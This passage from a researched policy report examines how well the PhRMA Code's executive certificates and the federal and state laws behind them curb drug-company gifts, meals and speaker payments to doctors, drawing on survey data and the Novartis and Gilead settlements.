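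| Sarbanes-Oxley 906 | The same two officers | The report complies with the law and is fair | SEC | Up to $5 million and 20 years in prison |
| Facebook order | Chief executive and compliance officers | The program and the company comply in all material respects | FTC | Individual civil and criminal penalties |
| New York cybersecurity rule | Highest-ranking executive and chief information security officer | Material compliance last year, or an account of the failures | State financial regulator | Fines under state law |
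| European disclosure letters | One senior executive | The company disclosed its payments as the code requires | EFPIA, which publishes the letters | None named |

Signers vouch for less in PhRMA's certificate than in any of the other five. Drug executives sign stronger certificates when a fraud settlement with the government requires it.

### Managers who sign upward

A chief executive cannot personally check every lunch that sales representatives provide or every line of a financial report, so many companies use sub-certification, in which managers sign statements about their own areas before the chief executive signs for the company. In a drug company, district sales managers might sign for their representatives, regional directors for their districts, and the head of sales for the regions. The statements would then go to the compliance officer and the chief executive.

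One objection is that this only produces paperwork, because each manager signs on the strength of the signatures below, and when something goes wrong everyone can blame the people below them. The Facebook order partly supports this objection. Under the order, the chief executive, when certifying, "shall rely, and be entitled to rely, solely on" personal knowledge, the sub-certifications, and a review of certain reports on privacy risks and incidents. If a manager signs something false and the reports don't reveal it, Zuckerberg can sign the company's certificate without lying.

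The usual reply is that sub-certification forces people to check. A manager who has to sign may ask questions that would otherwise wait, and will find it harder to claim afterwards that the matter was someone else's job. The Facebook order also supports this view. It lets the chief executive rely only on sub-certifications from knowledgeable staff who carry out the program. The chief executive must also read the summaries of the quarterly privacy reviews, and so can't plausibly deny knowing about the risks they describe.

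Which side is right seems to depend largely on what the managers have to sign. Suppose the company with 40 bad lunches has 50 district managers, each responsible for 200 visits. At least 10 of them have no violations in their districts. If the form reads "I am not aware of any violations", the others can probably sign it truthfully too, because they weren't at the lunches. The compliance officer would then learn nothing about the violations from the 50 signatures.

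Suppose managers had to report on the form how many visits they attended or checked, how many broke a rule, and what they did about each violation. A manager who checked none would have to write down a zero, and 50 of these forms together would be something like an audit. The compliance officer could also compare them with the company's own random checks. If a manager reported 30 clean visits and the auditors found three that broke a rule in the same district, the compliance officer would know which manager to question.

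This version is more work, and district managers still have a reason not to look too closely, because they often earn more when their representatives sell more. Sub-certification can pass upward what somebody in the company already knows or is willing to find out, but it won't do much about a violation that everyone in the district would prefer not to find. The company needs auditors from outside the sales force to find those violations.

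The PhRMA Code doesn't require sub-certification, and its certificate gives a company little reason to adopt the practice. The chief executive only has to confirm that procedures exist, and can get a reliable answer from the compliance officer in five minutes.

### What happened after Sarbanes-Oxley

The best natural experiment came just before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. On June 27, 2002, after the collapse of Enron and the WorldCom accounting scandal, the SEC ordered the chief executives and chief financial officers of more than 900 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent reports, most of them by August 14. If investors considered the oaths informative, share prices should have moved when executives swore them or failed to.

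Researchers disagree about whether investors responded to the certifications. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, compared companies that certified by the deadline with companies that did not, and found no meaningful market reaction to either group. They suggested that investors had already worked out which companies had doubtful accounts. Hirtle (2006), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, studied only the 42 bank holding companies under the order and found that their shares made unusual gains when they certified before the deadline. Banks are hard for outsiders to value, so investors may learn more from an executive's oath there than elsewhere. That would fit both results, but the evidence from banks covers only 42 companies over a few weeks.

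Share prices are also an indirect measure, because they reflect what investors believed, not whether executives behaved better. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) studied behavior in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, using company accounts from 1987 to 2005 to estimate how much companies inflated profits in two ways. One is to adjust accounting estimates, for instance by assuming that more customers will pay their bills. The other is to change the business itself, for instance by cutting research or offering end-of-quarter discounts to pull sales forward.

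Manipulation through accounting estimates had grown steadily until 2002 and fell significantly after the Act. Manipulation through business decisions had been declining before the Act and increased after it. Executives seem to have shifted from the method that a certificate of accurate accounts covers to one that it doesn't. An executive who cuts research to hit a profit target can truthfully certify the resulting accounts, even if the cut was bad for the company.

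This is probably the most useful finding for anyone designing a certificate, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the signature. The same Act created a new regulator for auditors, strengthened audit committees and required companies to assess their internal controls, and the scandals had already caused widespread alarm. Nearly all public companies came under the Act at about the same time, so there is no good comparison group of companies whose executives didn't sign.

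### Who has been punished for a false signature?

Few executives have faced punishment for the certificate alone. Carter Ledyard & Milburn's *SOX 302 Certifications* (2020) reviewed five years of SEC enforcement and found the agency reluctant to pursue violations of section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act unless there was also underlying fraud or a significant accounting irregularity. The law firm reads section 302 as implying strict liability, so an officer could be liable without intending to deceive anyone, but it notes that SEC actions still rely heavily on older securities laws.

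Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital chain HealthSouth, was the first chief executive criminally charged under Sarbanes-Oxley with certifying false accounts. HealthSouth had inflated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. Five of its former chief financial officers pleaded guilty, but Scrushy's lawyers argued that they had hidden the fraud from him, and in June 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count. A judge in a civil case later ordered him to pay shareholders about $2.9 billion.

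The acquittal shows how hard it is to prove what a chief executive knew, even with five subordinates ready to testify. But the certificate did affect one of the five. Weston Smith, the chief financial officer in August 2002, had taken part in the fraud before that year, yet he testified that he had planned to resign rather than sign the sworn statement. He let himself be talked into signing. The following March he went to the authorities, and he pleaded guilty to charges that included false certification. The signature can't be credited with exposing the fraud, since Smith had other reasons to be afraid by then.

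Signing a PhRMA certificate could hardly change conduct through conscience or fear of prison, because a compliance officer who knows of 40 lunches that broke the Code, or even 4,000, can sign without lying.

### Facebook after the order

The record of Facebook's certificates is more recent and harder to interpret. The FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2024) recounts that the independent assessor's first review, covering October 25, 2020 to April 22, 2021, found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy program that presented substantial risks to the public.

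The assessor's review covered a period before Zuckerberg had to sign anything, so it doesn't prove that the signatures failed. The FTC's order took effect in late April 2020, and the duty to certify began only with the first full quarter after the order's first anniversary. The review does show that an outsider with access could find problems within six months, at a company that had just paid $5 billion and knew that someone would check.

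In May 2023 the FTC ordered Meta to explain why the agency should not tighten its existing order against the company. The FTC alleged that Meta had failed to establish an effective privacy program, misrepresented how long some apps could keep receiving users' data, and let children on Messenger Kids talk to contacts their parents had not approved. None of these allegations concerned an executive signing a false certificate.

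Meta's lawyer told a hearing at the FTC (2024) that the company "vigorously" disputes the factual allegations against it. In its written response, Meta (2024) attributed the faults to technical errors and a coding oversight, and pointed out that it had disclosed them itself. If Meta's account is right, the faults may count slightly in favor of the order, because the executives' certificate depends on the company correcting material problems or reporting them to the FTC.

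The FTC's proposed remedy suggests that the agency had come to want more than executives' signatures. Meta would not be allowed to release any new or modified product until an outside assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy program fully complied with the order and had no material gaps. The assessor's signature would therefore directly affect Meta's business, which Zuckerberg's signature never did.

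The proposal has made little progress. Meta sued to stop the FTC from reopening the order, and in May 2025 an appeals court ruled that a federal district court could consider the challenge (Bloomberg Law, *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision*, 2025). In April 2026, almost three years after the FTC proposed the change, the government was still asking the court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to block the proceedings (MLex, *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening*, 2026).

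## Which laws give the Code its force?

A company that breaks the Code may also be breaking federal law, which carries large penalties, and at least four states have written the Code into their statutes. PhRMA itself can't fine a company or send anyone to prison for breaking the Code. Another industry could easily copy the Code's text, but these federal and state laws would not back the copy.

### How a dinner becomes a false claim

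The Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a federal crime to pay for prescriptions, referrals or purchases that a federal health program covers. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1320a–7b* (2020), a company commits a felony if it knowingly and willfully gives a doctor something of value to induce such a prescription, and so does a doctor who knowingly takes the payment in return for prescribing. In 2018, Congress doubled the maximum prison term for either offense to 10 years and quadrupled the maximum fine to $100,000. Prosecutors don't have to show that the company or the doctor knew about the statute.

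The hard part is usually proving why the company paid. According to HHS OIG's *OIG Compliance Program Guidance for Pharmaceutical Manufacturers* (2003), one unlawful purpose is enough to make a payment illegal, even if it also had a lawful purpose and the price was fair. Taken literally, this casts some doubt on the lunches the Code allows. A representative brings pizza to explain a drug, but also because the company hopes to sell more of it. Prosecutors are unlikely to bring a case over pizza, but a company can't be sure in advance at what point they would.

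The False Claims Act penalizes false bills to the government, and since 2010 a bill that results from a kickback has counted as a false claim. A drug company that buys a doctor a single dinner as a kickback is liable for causing the resulting Medicare bills, even if the pharmacy that submits them knows nothing about the dinner. The company owes three times the value of the bills plus a penalty for each one, which the law firm Whistleblower Law Collaborative (2024) put at up to $27,894.

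Suppose a company buys a cardiologist a $150 dinner to win prescriptions, and the cardiologist then writes 200 that Medicare pays for at $300 each. The bills come to $60,000, which the Act triples to $180,000. Penalties could add almost $5.6 million, for a maximum of about $5.8 million. Nearly all of that comes from penalties on each prescription, so even a company selling a cheap drug could owe millions.

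The government would have to show that the prescriptions resulted from the dinner, and courts have disagreed about how close the link must be. The cardiologist might have written 150 of the 200 prescriptions anyway. Companies usually settle for much less than the maximum, but its size gives them a good reason to settle.

The Act also gives people a reason to report the dinner. A private person can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, ordinarily 15% to 30%. A sales representative with three years of expense reports has much of the evidence and could collect millions from a large case. PhRMA refers complaints to the company's own compliance officer and pays the person who complained nothing.

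### Exclusion, and what companies sign to avoid it

Drug companies tend to fear exclusion more than fines. Medicare, Medicaid and other federal health programs won't pay for an excluded company's products, so a company whose patients are mostly over 65 could lose most of its sales. Exclusion is mandatory for at least five years after a criminal conviction under the Anti-Kickback Statute, and the OIG can also start proceedings to exclude a company without a conviction.

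If the OIG excluded a large manufacturer, patients would lose coverage for drugs they depend on, which gives the OIG a reason not to do it. The manufacturer knows this, but few boards would want to risk exclusion.

The company usually pays a settlement and signs a corporate integrity agreement, a compliance contract with the OIG that typically lasts five years. In return, the OIG agrees not to exclude it for the conduct the settlement covers.

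These agreements typically require much more than the Code does. The company hires an independent reviewer, who tests its systems, examines a sample of its transactions and reports the results to the OIG. Compliance staff ride along with sales representatives and sit in on speaker programs. With checks like these, the company with 40 bad lunches might observe one.

Executives also sign more certifications under these agreements. Managers in sales and marketing certify each year that, to the best of their knowledge, their units comply with federal health program and FDA requirements. A manager who can't sign has to explain why in writing. The compliance officer and often the chief executive certify that the company is complying with the agreement, except for any failures they describe. New York's cybersecurity form is similar.

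The agreements set their own penalties, so the OIG can penalize a breach without bringing a new fraud case. The penalty is commonly $50,000 for each false certification. A company can also be fined daily for missed duties and excluded from federal health care programs for a serious breach. A large drug company can easily afford $50,000, so the possibility of exclusion is more likely to make its executives check that a certification is accurate before signing it.

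However, only companies that have reached a settlement sign these agreements, so a company that has never faced a fraud case may never sign anything stronger than PhRMA's certificate.

### Good faith, but no immunity

The OIG has supported the Code almost from the start. It published draft guidance for drug makers in October 2002, three months after the first version of the Code took effect. The law firm Holland & Knight (2002) reported that the draft called the Code a good starting point for avoiding kickbacks, but also a "floor".

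In its final guidance of May 2003, the OIG wrote that following the Code would "substantially reduce the risk of fraud and abuse" and help show good faith, but would not protect a company as a matter of law. For legal protection, a company has to fit its payments into a safe harbor, an exception with strict conditions, such as the one for personal services contracts. A payment outside a safe harbor isn't automatically illegal, but the company is left to argue about its intentions.

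Evidence of good faith matters a lot under a statute that requires proof of intent. When prosecutors accuse a company of buying prescriptions with consulting fees, its account is more believable if it can produce a written contract, a record of why it needed the advice and evidence that it used the advice. The Code calls for all of these. But a public commitment to the Code can hurt a company that ignores it, since its executives can hardly claim they didn't know that treating doctors to golf was a problem.

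The guidance also helps with a weakness of the PhRMA certificate, which doesn't define adequate procedures. The OIG lists seven elements of an effective compliance program, including internal audits, a compliance officer and well-publicized disciplinary rules. It recommends that the compliance officer have direct access to the board as well as the chief executive. The guidance is voluntary, but a chief executive who certifies the company's procedures can at least compare them with the list.

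In 2003, more than five years before PhRMA did, the OIG told companies to train their sales forces. It also told them to teach sales staff the "minimum PhRMA Code standards" and, where appropriate, make random spot checks. The Code still doesn't explicitly call for spot checks.

The OIG published newer guidance for the whole health care sector in November 2023, but its 2003 guidance still matters to drug makers. California law refers to the 2003 document by name, and Akin (2024), another law firm, covered it in a guide to what the Justice Department and the OIG expect.

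### From a fraud alert to a ban on wine

The speaker rules show how a federal warning can end up in the Code and then in state law. The OIG first set rules for one drug maker, Novartis, in a corporate integrity agreement that was part of a settlement. In November 2020, it issued an alert to the whole industry about suspect speaker programs. Sidley's *Healthcare Update* (2020) noted that many of the alert's warning signs echoed the safeguards in the recent Novartis agreement.

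JD Supra called the alert rare and said the OIG had historically used such alerts to signal enforcement priorities. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Publication of OIG Special Fraud Alerts* (2022). Drug and device companies had reported nearly $2 billion in speaker-related payments to health professionals over three years. The OIG described past cases in which companies allegedly held programs at wineries and on fishing trips, or paid speakers only if they wrote a minimum number of prescriptions. In one case, the food and alcohol averaged more than $500 a person.

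The OIG quoted the Code's claim that speakers help to educate other health professionals, but said it was "skeptical about the educational value of such programs". It argued that doctors can get the same information from medical journals, online resources or the package insert, without a free dinner. This is a good argument against providing dinner but a weaker one against holding the talk, since a doctor may learn something by questioning a colleague who has used the drug.

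The Code barely addressed any of this in 2020. The 2009 version, which PhRMA had barely changed in its 2019 revision, covered meals and venues at speaker programs in a single sentence that allowed modest meals and called for a setting suited to conveying information.

PhRMA released its new rules less than nine months after the alert. They limit alcohol, venues and repeat attendance, and they bar friends and family who have no educational need of their own for the talk. The Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *PhRMA’s Updated Code for Industry Addresses Speaker Programs, Meals* (2021) reproduces most of them.

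PhRMA was less strict than the OIG on two points. The OIG was suspicious of programs about drugs with no new information in a long time. PhRMA told companies to consider recent changes in the information "or the importance of the availability of such educational programming", and a company could claim that importance for almost any talk. The OIG was also wary of companies that held many programs on the same drug. PhRMA let each company decide how often to use a speaker and set no limit on the number of programs.

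Neither the alert nor the revised Code created a new legal duty. But California requires drug companies to update their compliance programs within six months whenever PhRMA revises the Code. So companies there had to adopt a policy against paying for wine at speaker programs, even though no legislature had voted on that rule.

### Four states that wrote the Code into law

California has required drug companies to have policies for complying with the Code since July 2005. Under section 119402 of the California Health and Safety Code, each company must also set its own yearly dollar limit on the gifts and promotional items it gives any one health professional. The limit doesn't apply to the largest payments, which are speaking and consulting fees at fair market value.

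Each company must also declare in writing every year that it complies with its own program and with the law, and post the declaration on its website. Unlike PhRMA's certificate, this declaration is a statement about the company's conduct. Companies have found ways to soften it. Leadiant Biosciences' *Annual Declaration for Purposes of California Health & Safety Code* says that the company complies "in all material respects" to the best of its knowledge, and adds that it can't always prevent employees from departing from its policies. The company with 40 improper lunches could probably sign a declaration with those qualifications.

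California's section sets no penalty for making a false declaration or for failing to make one. The law firm Venable (2004) pointed out that other parts of the state's code contain both penalties and enforcement mechanisms, so a prosecutor might be able to apply one of those.

Nevada requires a drug company that employs someone to sell or market there to have a written marketing code, and adopting the latest PhRMA Code meets this requirement. According to the section's text on FindLaw, the company must audit itself every year and certify to the state pharmacy board that it did so and complies with its code. The board cannot require the company to disclose what the audit found, and the section sets no fine. The Nevada State Board of Pharmacy's *Marketing Code of Conduct and Electronic Pedigree Information* says that forms must arrive between May 1 and June 1, and that the board treats forms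 received outside that period as non-compliant.

The Connecticut General Statutes' *Pharmaceutical or medical device manufacturing company* lets the state investigate complaints that a drug company has failed to adopt and implement a suitable code, train its staff or conduct regular audits. The fine is up to $5,000 per violation. But the law refers to the PhRMA Code as it stood on January 1, 2010, so a company that serves wine at a speaker program today breaks the current Code but probably not the statute.

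Massachusetts has the strongest law of the four. The Massachusetts General Laws' *Pharmaceutical and Medical Device Manufacturer Conduct* directed the health department to write a marketing code at least as restrictive as the latest version of PhRMA's. Companies must comply with the state's code whether or not they have signed PhRMA's.

The Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *Pharmaceutical and Medical Device Manufacturer Conduct* requires a company to certify that, to the best of its knowledge, it complies, and that it has conducted its annual audits. The company must also report every incident of non-compliance to the department and the attorney general. The regulation defines a modest meal as one similar to what the doctor might buy when paying personally. This is still vague, because doctors' spending habits differ, but it is more specific than PhRMA's "local standards".

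A state can also loosen its law, as Massachusetts did. The law originally banned company-paid meals outside the doctor's office or hospital, but the legislature later removed the ban. Companies can now pay for modest meals at educational presentations elsewhere if they file quarterly reports on the location, the products discussed and the cost per person.

Massachusetts can fine a company up to $5,000 for each improper transaction or event. The Code of Massachusetts Regulations' *Pharmaceutical And Medical Device Manufacturer Conduct* limits the fine to knowing and willful violations, and bans retaliation against employees who help to enforce the rules. If all 40 improper lunches took place in Massachusetts and were knowing and willful violations, the maximum fine would be $200,000, though the duty to report them might worry the company more.

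| State | Version of the PhRMA Code | What the company states each year | Penalty in the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2002 version, plus each update within six months | That it complies, on its own website | None in the section |
| Nevada | Latest version is sufficient | That it conducted an audit and complies | None in the section |
| Connecticut | Version in effect on January 1, 2010 | Nothing under this section | Up to $5,000 per violation |
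| Massachusetts | State code at least as strict as the latest version | That it conducted audits and complies | Up to $5,000 per transaction or event |

Three of the four states therefore require a company to say that it complies, but none of the three laws requires the chief executive to sign personally. The chief executive does sign PhRMA's certification, but it is a weaker statement than the one these states require.

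### The payment database and the FDA

Open Payments, the federal database of what drug and device makers give doctors, lets outsiders check some of this. Congress created it in 2010 by passing the Physician Payments Sunshine Act, which PhRMA had accepted in revised form two years earlier. A company that knowingly fails to report a payment can be fined up to $100,000, with a cap of $1 million a year, before adjustments for inflation.

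Each entry lists the company, the doctor, and the date, amount and type of payment. The types include gifts and entertainment, so a signatory that reported taking a doctor to a baseball game would be publicly disclosing its own breach of the Code. Anyone can also add up the speaking fees a company paid a doctor, but they can't tell whether the total exceeds the company's cap, because the cap is private.

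The database is much less useful for the rules that need judgment. An entry for a $22 lunch doesn't show whether the representative stayed to talk, and an entry for a speaker's dinner doesn't show whether there was wine. Companies also report the data themselves, so the database is no more reliable than their expense records. The OIG used the database for its $2 billion figure, but most of the alert's details came from investigations.

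FDA rules support another part of the Code, which covers what representatives and paid speakers tell doctors. The Code calls for promotional materials to be accurate, properly substantiated and balanced between risks and benefits, and the FDA already requires all of this. PhRMA says companies should train their speakers because the FDA holds companies accountable for what those speakers present.

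Companies must send the FDA their promotional materials when they first use them, but the agency can't monitor every conversation a sales representative has in a clinic. Its authority over those conversations has also been less certain since 2012, when a federal appeals court overturned, on free speech grounds, the conviction of a representative who had promoted a drug for unapproved uses. Training may affect what representatives say more than enforcement does, since most will say roughly what their company taught them.

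### What each law holds up

The Anti-Kickback Statute gives the Code more of its force than any other law. The Code's rules on fair market value, written contracts and the choice of speakers all help a company show that it wasn't buying prescriptions. If buying prescriptions were legal, a company that followed these rules would give up sales for nothing. It would also have no use for evidence of good faith, because no prosecutor would be asking about its intentions.

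Without the False Claims Act, kickbacks would still be a crime, but companies would have less reason to fear lawsuits from their own employees. Internal audits and discipline would probably weaken most. At present, if a compliance officer ignores a sales representative's complaint about speaker fees, the representative could sue the company under the Act.

If exclusion disappeared, the Code's text could stay the same, but chief executives might take less interest in it, since companies can budget for fines and some would. The OIG would also struggle to get companies to sign corporate integrity agreements, because they sign to avoid exclusion. Losing only the agreements would matter less to most of the Code's signatories, who aren't under one, but the OIG would lose a way to test rules before recommending them to everyone.

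The 2003 guidance gives companies a reason to follow this particular code instead of writing an easier one. Without the guidance and later alerts, PhRMA might still allow wine at speaker programs. The state laws prevent companies that never signed up from ignoring the Code, and Massachusetts law also requires companies to report breaches.

Open Payments matters most for the bans on gifts and entertainment and for the limits on fees, because it lets journalists and researchers look up this spending. Without the database, they would depend on leaks and lawsuits. If the FDA's rules on promotion were repealed, companies would still want representatives who know the science but would have less reason to train them to mention side effects.

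Companies might keep the ban on pens and mugs even without any of these laws. The ban saves each of them a little money, and a competitor that breaks it is easy to catch because the gifts carry its logo.

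## Have drug companies kept to the codes they signed?

Nobody knows how often American drug companies break the PhRMA Code, because nobody keeps a record of violations. PhRMA refers each complaint to the company concerned and, as Undark's *Should the Pharmaceutical Industry Police Itself?* points out, has no equivalent of the British industry's panel, which rules on complaints. The American evidence is therefore indirect and comes from surveys of doctors, companies' own payment reports, and a few fraud cases in which prosecutors saw company records. Britain has many years of published rulings, though most concern misleading claims about drugs rather than gifts and dinners.

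### What doctors said they received

Two national surveys asked American doctors about their dealings with drug companies, one in late 2003 and early 2004 and the other in 2009. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* gives the results of the first. *Physician professionalism and changes in physician-industry relationships from 2004 to 2009* (Campbell, Rao and colleagues, 2010) reports the second, which 1,891 doctors answered, a response rate of 64.4%.

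| What doctors reported | 2003–04 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Any relationship with industry | 94% | 83.8% |
| Food and drink | 83% | 70.6% |
| Free drug samples | 78% | 63.8% |
| Reimbursed costs, such as for meetings | 35% | 18.3% |
| Payment for services, such as lectures | 28% | 14.1% |

Every figure fell, though most doctors still had some tie to industry. The surveys aren't perfectly comparable because the later one added psychiatrists, but the main reason it's hard to credit the Code is timing. According to American Medical News, the second survey took place in May 2009. It covered the previous year, so more than half of the period came before the revised Code took effect in January 2009. Some companies may have changed their habits early, because PhRMA had announced the revision in July 2008.

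The drop in free samples also suggests that something other than the Code was reducing contact between doctors and company representatives. The revision still allowed samples, yet the share of doctors receiving them fell by 14 percentage points, slightly more than the share receiving food. American Medical News reported that companies' spending on sales visits fell from $6.9 billion in 2005 to $6.3 billion in 2009, and that nearly a quarter of practices refused to see representatives at all. Dartmouth's *Recent Survey Provides an Updated National Estimate of Doctors’ Financial Ties* (2018) adds that some medical centers, employers and states have banned or restricted visits, payments or gifts.

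A Japanese comparison has a similar problem. *Changes in Japanese physicians’ relationships with the pharmaceutical industry* (Saito, Mukohara and colleagues, 2023) compared surveys from 2008 and 2021. The Japanese industry's code banned sticky notes, mouse pads and calendars in 2019, but the pandemic then restricted face-to-face meetings. If doctors received fewer calendars in 2021, either the code or the restrictions could explain it.

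### What companies report paying

The federal payment database shows no lasting fall in recent years. Its "general payments" cover everything outside research, including meals, speaking fees, consulting and travel. CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report on the Open Payments Program* (2026) puts them at $3.12 billion in 2018 and $3.72 billion in 2019. They dropped to $2.19 billion in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, then recovered to $3.84 billion in 2022 and were about $3.3 billion in both 2023 and 2024. For 2025, CMS's *Data Overview* gives $3.92 billion, the highest of the eight years.

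This doesn't prove that companies ignored the stricter speaker rules of 2022. Prices have risen by about a quarter since 2019, so the 2025 total is probably lower in real terms than in 2019. The database has also covered nurse practitioners and physician assistants since 2021, and it includes device makers, which the Code doesn't cover. More basically, the total would count a disguised bribe the same way as a genuine consulting fee.

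CMS relies on companies' own reports. In fiscal 2025 it completed four audits and imposed no fines. It contacted 1,211 companies about compliance, and its efforts led to 2,170 records being corrected or updated, very few compared with the 16 million records for 2024.

A company that pays kickbacks has good reason to hide them from the database. In August 2026 Veloxis Pharmaceuticals agreed to pay over $46 million to resolve criminal and civil liability for alleged kickbacks to health care professionals and specialty pharmacies, according to the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ's $46M Veloxis Settlement Signals Deeper Scrutiny of Pharma Referral Arrangements* (2026) mentions falsified expense reports. The $1.55 million penalty for the reporting violations was a record but a small part of the total. The settlement was only the Justice Department's third to include such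 violations.

### Can a lunch that follows the rules change a prescription?

The Code allows a modest lunch with a sales talk, so even perfect compliance wouldn't protect patients if these lunches affect prescribing. *Pharmaceutical Industry–Sponsored Meals and Physician Prescribing Patterns for Medicare Beneficiaries* (DeJong et al., 2016) compared payment records with Medicare prescriptions for four brand-name drugs. Nearly all the payments were meals, worth less than $20 on average. Doctors who had received a single meal promoting a drug were more likely to prescribe it over its alternatives. The odds were 18% higher for rosuvastatin, a cholesterol drug, and more than twice as high for desvenlafaxine, an antidepressant.

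The lunches may not have caused this difference, because representatives visit the doctors they expect to prescribe the drug. *Influence of pharmaceutical marketing on Medicare prescriptions in the District of Columbia* acknowledges the same possibility. It found that doctors and other prescribers who received less than $500 in gifts in 2013 had an average cost per prescription claim of $114, against $85 for those who received nothing. *Association between industry payments and prescribing costly medications* has the same problem, despite its larger sample of 667,278 doctors. It found that doctors who took industry money had higher odds of prescribing expensive drugs of uncertain benefit. The link was stronger when the payment came from the drug's own manufacturer, but it would also be stronger if companies targeted the doctors who already prescribed their drugs most.

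*Association between industry payments and prescriptions of long-acting insulin* shows how large this problem can be. It matched 102,590 doctors on their characteristics and compared those who received payments for these insulins in 2016 with those who didn't. The paid doctors had about 58 more Medicare claims for the drugs in 2017. But the change in claims since 2016 differed by only 2.4 between the two groups, so most of the gap already existed in 2016. Earlier payments may explain some of it, but much of it probably reflects which doctors the companies chose to pay.

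The most persuasive evidence comes from hospitals that changed their rules. *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (Larkin et al., 2017) compared doctors at 19 academic medical centers that restricted sales visits between 2006 and 2012 with similar doctors elsewhere. After the restrictions, the market share of the promoted drugs fell by 1.67 percentage points more at the centers than among the other doctors, from a starting share of about 19%. Comparing changes over time accounts for fixed differences between doctors, but a hospital that restricts visits may also discourage expensive drugs in other ways.

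Enforcement seems to have mattered too. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of the 11 centers that limited gifts, restricted representatives' access and set up a way to enforce the rules, but at only one of the other eight centers. PhRMA's Code limits gifts, but it lets doctors' offices decide how much access to give representatives and leaves enforcement to the companies.

The review *Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry* reports no significant association between attending industry-paid lunches or dinners and asking a hospital to stock the company's drug. But it also describes doctors who prescribed about three times as much of two drugs after an expenses-paid trip to a company symposium, while insisting that the trip had made no difference. Small meals probably have a small effect on a typical doctor, but across hundreds of thousands of doctors that effect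 could still cost Medicare a lot.

### Novartis and its dinners

In July 2020 Novartis agreed to pay $678 million to settle claims about its speaker programs. *Lessons From Novartis' $678M Speaker Program Settlement* (Bentivoglio, Dunn and Berry, 2020) describes this as the largest settlement ever focused on such programs. The case began in 2011, when a Novartis sales representative filed a whistleblower suit. The government alleged that the company had organized tens of thousands of sham educational events and paid doctors "who gave no meaningful presentations" (VA OIG, *Acting Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces $678 Million Settlement Of Fraud Lawsuit*, 2020).

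Novartis admitted much of the conduct, and *Novartis' $678 Million Settlement Sets Guideposts for Life Sciences Industry Speaker Programs* (Dunn and Florence, 2020) lists the admissions. The company gave its representatives prescribing data, which they used to pick heavy prescribers as speakers. It held programs at sporting events, wine tastings and some of the most expensive restaurants in the United States. Some employees falsified records to make a dinner look cheaper than it was. According to the Justice Department, the company also paid thousands of times for the same groups of doctors to have dinner together, and some groups took turns as the paid speaker.

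The company had a compliance program, but it monitored only a small number of events and told representatives in advance when an audit was coming. Complaints about possible kickbacks accumulated without an answer. Its compliance materials objected to emails that advocated kickbacks because people should be careful what they put in writing, and suggested using the telephone instead. An executive could perhaps have certified that the company had policies and procedures in place, but it would have been hard to argue that this advice fostered compliance.

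Whether Novartis broke a promise it had signed is harder to establish. Novartis says on its website that it follows the enhanced PhRMA Code that took effect in January 2009, but this doesn't show that its executives certified anything or that PhRMA listed the company in a given year. About 90% of the events in the case also took place before 2009, according to Bentivoglio and colleagues, and PhRMA had no certificate or list at that time. The 2002 Code already restricted entertainment, however, so some of these events broke its rules whether or not anyone at Novartis had signed them.

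The yearly rate of events seems to have fallen by roughly three quarters after the 2009 revision, but the revision may not be the reason. The case covered conduct from 2002 to 2011, and if the events had been spread evenly over those ten years, only about 70% would have come before 2009, rather than the actual 90%. The whistleblower sued in 2011, so the last year may be incomplete. In 2010, Novartis also signed a corporate integrity agreement with the OIG and settled an earlier case about kickbacks for three of the same drugs. Any of these could explain the drop as well as the revision could.

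The 2020 settlement came with a new integrity agreement that went much further than PhRMA's rules. Novartis can't provide alcohol or hold speaker programs in restaurants, and outside doctors can speak only online and only within 18 months of a drug's approval for a new use. The company can pay them no more than $100,000 in total for each newly approved product or use, and no more than $10,000 to each doctor. Compliance staff must spend 60 full days a year riding along with sales representatives. A senior executive must certify that, to the best of their knowledge, the company kept to the limits on outside speakers, and must describe any failures. If the certification is wrong, the government can seek money from the executive personally.

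### Gilead and the James Beard House

Gilead's case covers later years, from January 2011 to November 2017, when any company could sign PhRMA's certificate. In April 2025 Gilead agreed to pay $202 million over speaker programs for its HIV drugs, according to *U.S. Attorney Announces $202 Million Settlement With Gilead Sciences* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York).

Gilead admitted holding 157 programs at the James Beard House in New York, where a typical dinner had about six courses, each with a matching drink. More than 250 prescribers attended dinners on the same topic at least three times within six months, and more than 80 attended at least five. Gilead also flew speakers to places such as Hawaii and New Orleans, sometimes at the speaker's request. One speaker received over $300,000 in fees and wrote prescriptions that cost federal programs more than $6 million.

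Gilead (2025) said it settled to avoid the cost and distraction of litigation, called the affair a "legacy compliance matter" and maintained that the programs had educated health care professionals. Some of the programs probably did, but a doctor seems unlikely to learn much from a fifth dinner on the same topic in six months.

Gilead joined PhRMA in January 2019, according to Drug Store News' *PhRMA adds Genentech, Gilead Sciences to membership roster* (2019). Pink Sheet's *PhRMA Adds Genentech, Gilead To Its Ranks* describes it as a first-time member, so it was not a member during the years in question. Non-members can also sign the Code, and the membership dates don't show whether Gilead had. Its dinners therefore can't fairly be counted as a signatory's breach.

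Gilead's settlement shows how little a company's procedures may achieve. Gilead (2026) dates its compliance program to July 2005, when California began to require drug companies to have one that included policies for complying with the Code. The program was therefore in place throughout the period of the improper payments, yet Gilead admitted in the settlement that its "policies and procedures failed to prevent" them. If its executives had signed PhRMA's certificate in those years, the certificate might well have been true.

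The Code was also weaker then. A six-course dinner was hardly the modest meal it called for, but PhRMA did not adopt its rules against alcohol and repeat attendance until 2022. Nothing in the 2009 text barred a doctor from attending Gilead's events five times.

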